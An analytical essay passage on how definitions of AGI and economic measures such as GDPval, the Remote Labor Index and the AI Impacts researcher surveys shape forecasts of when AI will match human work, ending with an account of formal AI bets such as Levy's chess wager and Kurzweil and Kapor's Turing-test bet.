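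Prices on the freelance platform Upwork have moved much less than in this example. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that clients there signed 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. Total spending on this work so rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65). But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The two sources may count different contracts, and neither measures how good the AI was.

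Suppose AI does all remote work almost for free, but people still earn good money from manual work. Most paid work would then be manual, and few people would accept that machines outperform them at most of it. This supports waiting until the economy has adjusted. The history of farming supports the other reading. If someone in 1800 wanted to know how much farm machinery would matter, and heard that farming would be about 1% of the British economy in 2025, she might conclude that the machinery would hardly matter. In fact, it freed most of the population to do other work.

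A testable prediction is better based on the work that exists when it is made, because the forecaster can fix a list of occupations and their wages, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. But ordinary progress can eventually make such a prediction come true. If plain software automated 1% of today's tasks each year, most of them would be automated after 51 years, without anything that people would call the arrival of AGI. A fixed list is therefore reasonable for a forecast about 2030 but poor for one about 2080.

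### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures AI's progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it doesn't depend on the price of work.

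A job counts towards Nilsson's fraction however little it pays, so the fraction doesn't change if the price of the work falls from $100 to $1. "Acceptably" is also an easier standard than "outperform", because the machine only has to be good enough for the job. Since the test measures what machines can do, they could pass it before any employer had used one.

But a forecaster has to decide how to count jobs. The US government publishes wage estimates for about 830 occupations. If each counts once, a trade with a few hundred workers counts as much as one with millions, and half the occupations could be automated while most people worked in the other half. Weighting occupations by their number of workers fixes this, but the weights change as people leave the automated jobs, so the farming objection applies again unless the forecaster keeps the weights constant.

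New jobs are another difficulty. Nilsson preferred general systems, which could learn jobs as people do, to a special program for each job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electronic calculators, which replaced people who did sums for a living. Those people retrained for other work, which the calculators couldn't learn but a machine with general cognitive skills could. A forecaster who has this kind of machine in mind could require it to learn several jobs that didn't exist when the forecast was made.

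### Why people might keep their jobs anyway

Even if machines could pass Nilsson's test in full, people might still have paid work because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. There are only a few such machines, and a report sells for $10. In the time the machine takes to teach one lesson, it could write five reports worth $50, so a school would rather pay a person anything less than $50 for the lesson. The person could write only one report in the time she takes to teach a lesson, worth $10, so she will gladly teach for $30. She has a comparative advantage in teaching, even though the machine is twenty times as fast.

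The worker's wage depends on machines being scarce. If anyone can rent another machine for $20 an hour, a report costs 20 cents and a lesson costs $1. Teaching is still her comparative advantage, because the machine still gives up five reports to teach one lesson, but nobody will pay her more than $1 for a lesson. Comparative advantage shows that people can find something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn from it.

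Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, bet in *Import AI 464* that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are expanding their comparative advantages. He seems to mean the tasks that people can still do better or more cheaply than AI systems, and those could run out. In the economists' sense of the term, people would still have a comparative advantage in something unless AI systems were better than them by exactly the same factor at everything.

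Employment figures are a poor test of whether machines have surpassed people. Schools may keep teachers who teach worse than a machine, or may replace better teachers with a machine because it costs less.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test models on a broad sample of paid work. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. A language model classified the tasks. The resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so even a perfect score would cover less than a third of paid work by value.

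Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation were given the request and the reference files, and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. This usually took over an hour. The published results come from 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts marked each attempt. Some experts could probably guess which work came from an AI, since Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Two experts marking the same work agreed 71% of the time, so the rankings depended a good deal on taste.

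The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 74% by February 2026. That model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Two equally good workers who tied 14% of the time would each win or tie 57% of the time, so the model was well ahead of the experts on these tasks. A slightly weaker version of GPT-5.2 won only 50% of its comparisons, which is not "most", but won or tied 71%, so its result depends on how a judge treats ties.

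In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran GDPval tasks on GPT-6 Astra. Its version of the test ranks models against one another and includes no human work, so its results can't update the 74% figure.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that clients had paid for, so they bought old work from freelancers on Upwork, for an average of $41 a project, and added some from elsewhere. Their Remote Labor Index (RLI) has 240 projects, each with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise these averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

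Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. At the launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus had the best rate, 2.5%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.

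Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the completed projects had cost. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded at cheap ones. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate, 2.1%, but Sonnet's completed projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. A prediction that the two would be equal would therefore be correct for automation rate but not for dollar value.

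A further measure, which they call autoflation, is the fall in the cost of the whole list when AI does the projects it can do more cheaply:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human price},\ \text{cheapest successful AI})}{\sum \text{human price}}$$

Suppose the list has three projects, which people did for $100, $200 and $700. An AI completes the first for $5 and fails at the other two. The cost of the list falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. If the AI's price then drops to $1, autoflation rises to 9.9%. Because the human prices stay fixed, cheaper machines can't lower autoflation the way they lowered the machines' share of value in the ten-task economy.

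AI work isn't always cheaper than human work. The Center for AI Safety set a budget of $150 a project for Fable 5, but half of the projects had cost $200 or less when people did them. An AI that spent its whole budget would save little on many of these and would cost more than people did on the cheapest.

The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. A judge can go wrong on projects like GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign, which included a good-looking picture and a crude 3D model. The picture came from an image generator and did not match the 3D model, but an evaluator would have to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch. A forecast about the automation rate should therefore specify human evaluators.

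### How one test gives 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. Both figures could be accurate, because the tests cover different work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and usually produce an Office document. RLI projects are mainly visual or audio work, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the results in a web browser. AI models are generally worse at visual and audio work than at text.

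GDPval and the RLI also use different standards. GDPval's experts say which of two unlabelled documents they prefer. The RLI's evaluators know which work is the professional's, because they use it as the reference, and they reject anything a client would send back. In the first round, about 18% of the AI's files were corrupt and 36% of its deliverables were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

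Project length doesn't seem to explain the difference, even though RLI projects take people about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the long ones. This is also a reason for caution about METR's time horizon, which relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That assumption seems to work for software but fails on this mixture of projects.

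Tools explain part of the gap. In the first round, agents had one hour for each project and little of the right software. Brand and Burnham noted that the best score was still only about 4% after the organisers extended the time and added programs. For the July 2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts, so some of the rise to 15.8% may have come from better conditions rather than better models.

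Neither test is a random sample of paid work. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people or using a company's own software, and the RLI leaves out tutoring, teamwork and anything else that requires contact with the client. In both tests, someone has already worked out what needs doing and collected the files. Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores would mean workers delegating more and spending more time checking, rather than whole professions disappearing. They also described a third test, APEX-Agents, in which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks and hid the useful documents among irrelevant ones. The best score on that test was 30%.

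### Which quantity each definition uses

| Definition or measure | What it compares | What prices are for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-domain definition of AGI | What a person and a machine can do | Nothing |
| Nilsson's employment test | What they can do | Deciding what counts as a job |
| OpenAI's charter | What they can do at work | Deciding which work counts, and perhaps how much |
| HLMI | What they can do, and at what cost | The machine has to be cheaper |
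| GDPval | What they produce | Choosing the occupations |
| RLI automation rate | What they produce | Finding projects that had a market value |
| RLI dollars earned and autoflation | What the product sells for | Weighting the projects |

None of these measures assesses moral worth. The table also shows that GDPval's score doesn't include prices, despite its name. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations, but then counted a one-hour task as much as one that took a week.

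### What prices leave out

A nanny who looks after a child for $20 an hour is doing economically valuable work. If the child's father does the same things, his work has no price because nobody pays him. National accounts leave out most unpaid care in the home for the same reason. A machine that was worse than parents at looking after children could still count as an AGI under the charter definition, as long as it did well at enough paid work.

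Play and friendship are harder cases because they may not have a product, and it isn't clear what it would mean to outperform a friend. A machine can build a better sandcastle than a four-year-old, but the child would then miss the fun of building it. Someone could pay a companion to come to dinner every week, but the payment would change what the visits meant.

People buy some services partly because a person provides them. Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for years, but people still follow human championships. Someone may want a human priest at a funeral, or a song performed by the person who wrote it. Even if a machine copied every note, the buyer might value the performance less because a machine gave it. If the economy adjusted so that such services made up most of people's spending, machines could never outperform people at most economically valuable work, however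 capable they became.

Prices also leave out how work affects the worker. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, criticises the standard economic assumption that people don't care what their work involves as long as the wage makes up for lost leisure. Research on unemployment has found that people who lose their jobs suffer from more than the loss of income. Spencer also thinks some economists have now gone too far the other way and treat work as almost always good for people, although many jobs harm those who do them. When a machine takes over a task for $1, the price doesn't show whether the person who used to do it has lost work they valued or escaped a job that made them miserable.

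### Vallor's case against "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a more basic objection. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she accepts that AI can be dangerous and needs governing, but she rejects the word "superhuman" and the economic definitions behind it. Her argument has roughly five steps.

1. "Superhuman" means human, only more so. Superman loves, grieves and doubts as well as flying. A cheetah is faster than any person, but nobody calls it superhuman.
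2. Being human includes feeling, self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. Playing with your child uses intelligence, but it isn't a task with a solution.
3. Today's AI has none of these qualities, so doing tasks faster or better doesn't make it superhuman.
4. People who call it superhuman anyway imply that the missing qualities don't matter, and that a person is a machine for completing tasks.
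5. That idea does harm. Employers have long treated workers as machines to discard when their output drops, and schools already train children to produce the expected answers to tests.

Vallor raised part of this with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, at a conference in September 2023. On his website, Bengio defined superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". By her account, he interrupted her question to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform any computation a brain does. She adds that he was more conciliatory when he later returned to the question.

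Bengio's questions are about what machines might become. If the brain is a machine, another machine could perhaps one day have everything on Vallor's list. That doesn't show that current systems do, or that completing tasks is all a brain does. Vallor allows that brains might do some kind of biological computation. But she reads a lot into his answer when she takes him to believe that people are only task machines, because someone can refuse to accept a premise in a hurried exchange without believing the opposite.

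The first step of her argument is also weaker than it looks. When chess players call a program superhuman, they mean only that it beats every person at chess. Vallor points out that by such a loose definition, superhuman machines have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. She considers this result absurd, but calling Colossus "superhuman at breaking codes" is accurate and insults nobody. The word causes problems when speakers don't say what the machine is superhuman at.

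The fourth and fifth steps are claims about how words affect people, and Vallor supports them mainly with her own observations. She writes that when someone says in a lecture or an online forum that ChatGPT is only generating likely words, another person will reply in earnest, "But so are we". This suggests that the idea is in circulation, but it doesn't show that definitions of AGI are the cause.

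### Can an economic threshold predict without ranking people?

Defenders of economic definitions can reply that they aren't ranking anyone. A government that expects machines to do most paid work needs to plan for lost wages and lower income-tax receipts, and can do so without any view about what people are worth. Responding to the fear that AI will leave people "economically useless", the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes wrote that this is bad only if people need to be economically useful to survive. Most adults currently do need to earn money or depend on someone who does, which is a good reason to forecast how machines will affect earnings.

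A threshold may not predict those consequences well. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the RLI's projects. Huxiu cites a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects that year, in which writing jobs fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20%. The RLI contains little writing, so a low score on it didn't mean that writers' jobs were safe. Clients can also write a product description with a chatbot instead of hiring someone, so demand can fall without any AI completing a whole project alone. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was particularly hurting contracts of $500 or less.

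AI can also change what clients are willing to pay for. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and client ratings together became about 8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have given less weight to skill and more to price, a change that a measure of ability alone would not show, because the freelancers' skills were no worse than before.

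These findings support keeping economic measures for economic questions. They don't explain why OpenAI calls its threshold "artificial general intelligence". That name turns a forecast about paid work into a claim about minds. Johnson asked why economic value should define general intelligence, and defending the threshold as only a prediction of consequences doesn't answer her question. If OpenAI had called it "labour-replacing AI", Vallor would have less to object to, and forecasters could still use the same list of jobs, wages and judge.

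## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

In surveys of AI researchers, asking about jobs instead of tasks has moved the forecast by more than half a century. Most of the evidence comes from four surveys that Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. All four asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about full automation of labour, meaning the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

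### Every task or every occupation

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before and received 352 replies. Most respondents answered a question about HLMI, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a question about full automation of labour, which concerns occupations instead of tasks and requires only that someone could build such machines, not that anyone uses them.

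The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, which means 2061. For full automation of labour, the figures were 20 years and 122 years, which means 2138. (A later paper gives 2136.)

The two dates ought to be close together, and if anything full automation should come first. Every occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation that way too. For any year *t*, consistent forecasts would satisfy

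$$P(\text{full automation by } t) \geq P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

HLMI covers every task, and deciding what to do is itself a task. So the fact that a head teacher has to decide which of twenty problems to deal with first doesn't show that a job is more than its tasks.

Different people answered the two questions, so this result doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent. But respondents were given one question or the other at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same views about AI.

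The gap reappeared in every later survey. In 2022, 738 researchers put HLMI at 2060 and full automation at 2164, 104 years later. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues in October 2023. The 1,714 who answered the HLMI question put it at 2047, and the 774 who answered the full automation question put it at 2116, 69 years later. In both definitions, respondents were told to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

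AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported that the forecast for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the forecast for full automation to 2098, a gap of 56 years (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). About 10% of the 19,874 invitations got a response. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

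### How respondents may have read the questions

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the gap the weirdest part of the 2023 results. He asked whether researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people, including AI research, to go largely unused for several generations. The two groups more likely had different things in mind.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. An earlier version of the 2023 paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), listed several possibilities. Some respondents may have estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

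Physical work seems to be only part of the explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, the survey's respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The largest categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). Construction and other manual trades were not among the top five.

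Thinking about particular jobs may itself have made the forecasts later. The full-automation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, while the HLMI group was asked about "every task" without this step. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America gave a median of about 124 years for automating the job of AI researcher and 74 years for HLMI. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 109 and 30. One occupation should not take longer to automate than every task, so the word "all" in "all occupations" can't be the only problem. Perhaps people don't appreciate how much "every task" includes until someone asks them to picture a job they know well.

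The HLMI question was also the only one that told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or an economic collapse could therefore have given a later date for full automation without thinking it any harder to achieve. Nobody has tested how much each difference between the questions contributes, so we don't know whether the HLMI date (2042) is too early or the full-automation date (2098) too late. A journalist could report either date from this survey as what AI researchers expect.

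### Asking for a year or for a probability

The forecast also changes with the kind of number respondents are asked to give, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities version and estimated how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years version and estimated the probability that the event would happen within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

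A person with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast with either version of the question. But the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combined the two with equal weight and got 2047.

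To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. They used the cumulative gamma distribution, which gives the chance that the event happens within *t* years as

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. They then averaged all the curves, year by year. The "median" that newspapers quote is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%, and it can differ from the middle respondent's own date. If three people give HLMI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance by 2040, the average is 35%, although the person in the middle said 10%.

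The gamma curve has two other drawbacks. It always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks the event may never happen. It also starts at zero, so it can't represent someone who thinks the event is already possible.

### A lower threshold in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a less demanding definition, asking when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". This definition allows a different machine for each task, lets machines fail at up to a tenth of them, and has no condition about cost. In late 2019, 289 researchers gave a combined forecast of 2060.

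That is almost the same as the 2016 forecast for HLMI, although HLMI is harder to reach. Either the lower threshold made little difference to respondents' forecasts, or researchers had become less optimistic by 2019 and the two changes cancelled out.

Zhang and colleagues had some evidence for the second explanation. They also asked people who had answered the 2016 survey the original HLMI question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. If everyone's forecasts had moved 14 years later, the new definition would have made them earlier by roughly the same amount. But the change among the 49 was not statistically significant, and people who had studied in Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, were less likely to answer the second time.

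Zhang and colleagues also combined forecasts differently, taking the median *k* and the median θ instead of averaging the curves. This moved the 2016 forecast for HLMI only from 2061 to 2058, but it may have mattered more for some other questions. The original paper put the 2016 forecast for AI writing a bestselling book at 2049, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 2059.

### Forecasters, a panel and a website

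In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Some of the forecasts, which Rose Hadshar summarised with the institute, vary widely with the definition used. The superforecasters' median date for a single AI system that could pass four listed tests was 2060. But in a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070, defined in the survey as world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%.

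These answers come from largely the same pool of people, but participants in the tournament had incentives to be accurate and discussed their forecasts in teams. The later survey had no such incentives or team discussions, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was under way.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a further definition of AGI and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under this definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

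The condition makes the date sound earlier than it is. If an expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, her overall chance for 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

Her overall median comes later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

The question also asks panellists to predict what other panellists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute has had to correct its reporting of a similar result. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*, a critic who writes as titotal objected that the institute had presented such an answer as the probability of a scenario. The revised report instead states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI most closely matches the "rapid" scenario. An expert who was certain of rapid progress could still give a low number if she expected her colleagues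 to disagree.

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, one on "weakly general AI" and one on the "first general AI system", which has harder criteria, including a task for a robot. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the second, with about 1,900. In October 2022, according to Hadshar, the medians were 2028 and 2040. The median for the easier question has hardly moved in almost four years, while the gap between the two has shrunk from about twelve years to about four.

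A survey of only 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 produced some of the earliest dates. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the median respondent expected it in three to five years. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence, a system far better than the best experts, already existed.

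| Question | Date asked | Comparison group | Domain | Threshold | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2016 | Human workers | Every task | Better and cheaper | 2061 |
| | 2022 | Same | Same | Same | 2060 |
| | 2023 | Same | Same | Same | 2047 |
| | 2024 | Same | Same | Same | 2042 |
| HLMI, 49 people asked again | 2019 | Same | Same | Same | 2076 |
| Full automation of labour | 2016 | Human workers | Every occupation | Better and cheaper | 2138 |
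| | 2022 | Same | Same | Same | 2164 |
| | 2023 | Same | Same | Same | 2116 |
| | 2024 | Same | Same | Same | 2098 |
| Human-level machine intelligence | 2019 | Median person paid to do the task | Economically relevant tasks | Better at over 90% of them | 2060 |
| Advanced AI, superforecasters | 2022 | Depends on the test | Four tests | One system passes all four | 2060 |
| AGI, expert panel | 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better, and most panellists agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
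| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | 2026 | Depends on the test | A list of tests | One system passes all | 2028 |
| General AI, Metaculus | 2026 | Depends on the test | A harder list | One system passes all | 2032 |
| AGI, Cybernews | 2026 | Well-trained person | A wide range of intellectual tasks | At least as good | 2029–2031 |

### Which differences come from the wording?

The median forecasts range from 2028 to 2164, but we can't attribute all of that range to definitions. Surveys with different definitions usually also have different respondents, and often took place in different years.

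Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Asking the same question of a group with more respondents who had studied in Asia would have produced an earlier date. By 2023, the difference between Asia and everywhere else was 11 years.

Forecasts also depend on the year of the survey. The HLMI forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues, but researchers from the new venues and the original two had similar opinions, so researchers probably did change their minds. The forecast for full automation moved by 48 years in that last year, so few respondents can have had firm views about the 22nd century.

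Researchers use random assignment to separate the effect of wording from these other causes. If a computer assigns each person one of the two questions at random, both groups will have about the same mix of countries, employers and temperaments, and will answer in the same month. With enough people, a large difference between the groups' forecasts must then come from the questions. This works even when only 10% of those invited reply, although the result describes only the kind of people who replied. Asking the same people both questions works less well, because they may adjust their second answer to fit their first.

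By this standard, the questions caused both the gap between HLMI and full automation and the gap between 17 and 34 years. But random assignment measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two groups' questions. In the first case, those differences include the instruction about disruption and the list of jobs, as well as the definitions. To measure the effect of the definitions alone, a survey would have to give both groups the same instructions and the same preceding questions.

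We can't use the 2060 forecast from 2019 to measure the effect of lowering the threshold to 90% of tasks, because those respondents were not a random half of a larger group. We also can't say that the expert panel's definition added eight years to the 2042 forecast for HLMI. The panel's definition should be easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work and has no condition about cost. But the panel, answering more than a year after the HLMI survey, still gave a later date, so the difference probably has more to do with who answered, or with the requirement that most panellists agree. The two Metaculus medians make a better comparison because they come from the same site on the same day, but forecasters there choose which questions to answer.

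### Milestones that come due sooner

The surveys also asked about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and assembling Lego, with forecast dates that fall within the forecasters' lifetimes. The 2016 survey had 32 of these milestones, and respondents expected machines to reach 20 of them within ten years, or by mid-2026.

| Forecast (year asked) | Expected by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur (2016) | 2024 | Probably met for widely spoken languages |
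| Write a good high-school history essay (2016) | 2026 | Met early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person (2016) | 2027 | Driverless trucks exist, but the whole job is harder to judge |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (2023) | 2042 | A workshop has accepted an AI-written paper |

The predicted date for the essay milestone was about three years too late. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a test for American high-school students that includes essays.

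Trucks are a harder case. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with nobody at the wheel, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. A truck driver may also secure the load, handle paperwork and change a tyre. The forecast's outcome could depend on whether these tasks count as part of the job.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the AI-written paper. An automated system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so a judge could reasonably refuse to call the paper "high-quality", but it appeared long before 2042. The same work reports that some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI. That makes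 another forecast from 2023, that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, seem fairly likely to come true.

Even a detailed milestone can leave room for argument. One was for an AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II using only video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received game information through a special interface, and a few people could still beat it. Someone who remembered the milestone only as "AI beats people at StarCraft" might count it as met.

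Forecasts about narrow tasks changed less than the broad ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, though 11 moved later. If researchers had reached their HLMI dates by adding up the tasks machines still couldn't do, a 13-year change in those dates would be surprising. They may have been responding more to a general impression of how fast AI was improving.

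In the surveys, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. A demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but a task may also be feasible without one. For example, one milestone was superhuman play at the mobile game Angry Birds. If no program achieves it by the forecast date, the reason may be that no large laboratory chose to try.

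## How have precisely worded predictions been judged?

Survey respondents face no penalty for a vague forecast. But people who bet on a forecast, or sign a contract that depends on one, have a reason to write down their terms, and someone eventually has to apply those terms to what happened.

### Levy's chess bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years, and Levy bet that none would. The British AI researcher Donald Michie took McCarthy's side. The stake began at £500 and grew as others joined. To win, the researchers needed a program to beat Levy in a match by the end of August 1978.

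These terms required almost no judgment, because the rules of chess determine who has won and the human baseline was one named man, Levy. In the last days of the bet, he played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, in Toronto. He drew the first game and lost the fourth, but he won the match, and nobody disputed the result. Ten years had been too short for a computer to beat even Levy, a much easier target than the world championship, which Simon and Newell had expected a computer to win by 1968.

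The result was clear, but another player of the same strength, without Levy's experience of computers, might have lost the match. Levy knew how such programs played, so he steered for quiet positions where a program that looked only a few moves ahead couldn't form a plan. He lost the fourth game after trying a sharp opening instead. The result also didn't show how close programs were to beating him. Levy said afterwards that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968, and in 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him four games to none.

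### Kurzweil against Kapor

Alan Turing's 1950 paper didn't specify how long a judge should question the candidates or how much the judge should know. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor therefore had to write their own rules in 2002, when Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

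The procedure is in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*:

- Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on a committee of three, and together they choose someone with a middle position for the last seat. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses.
- The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews.
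- Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils. Suppose the judges give these ranks.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
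| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
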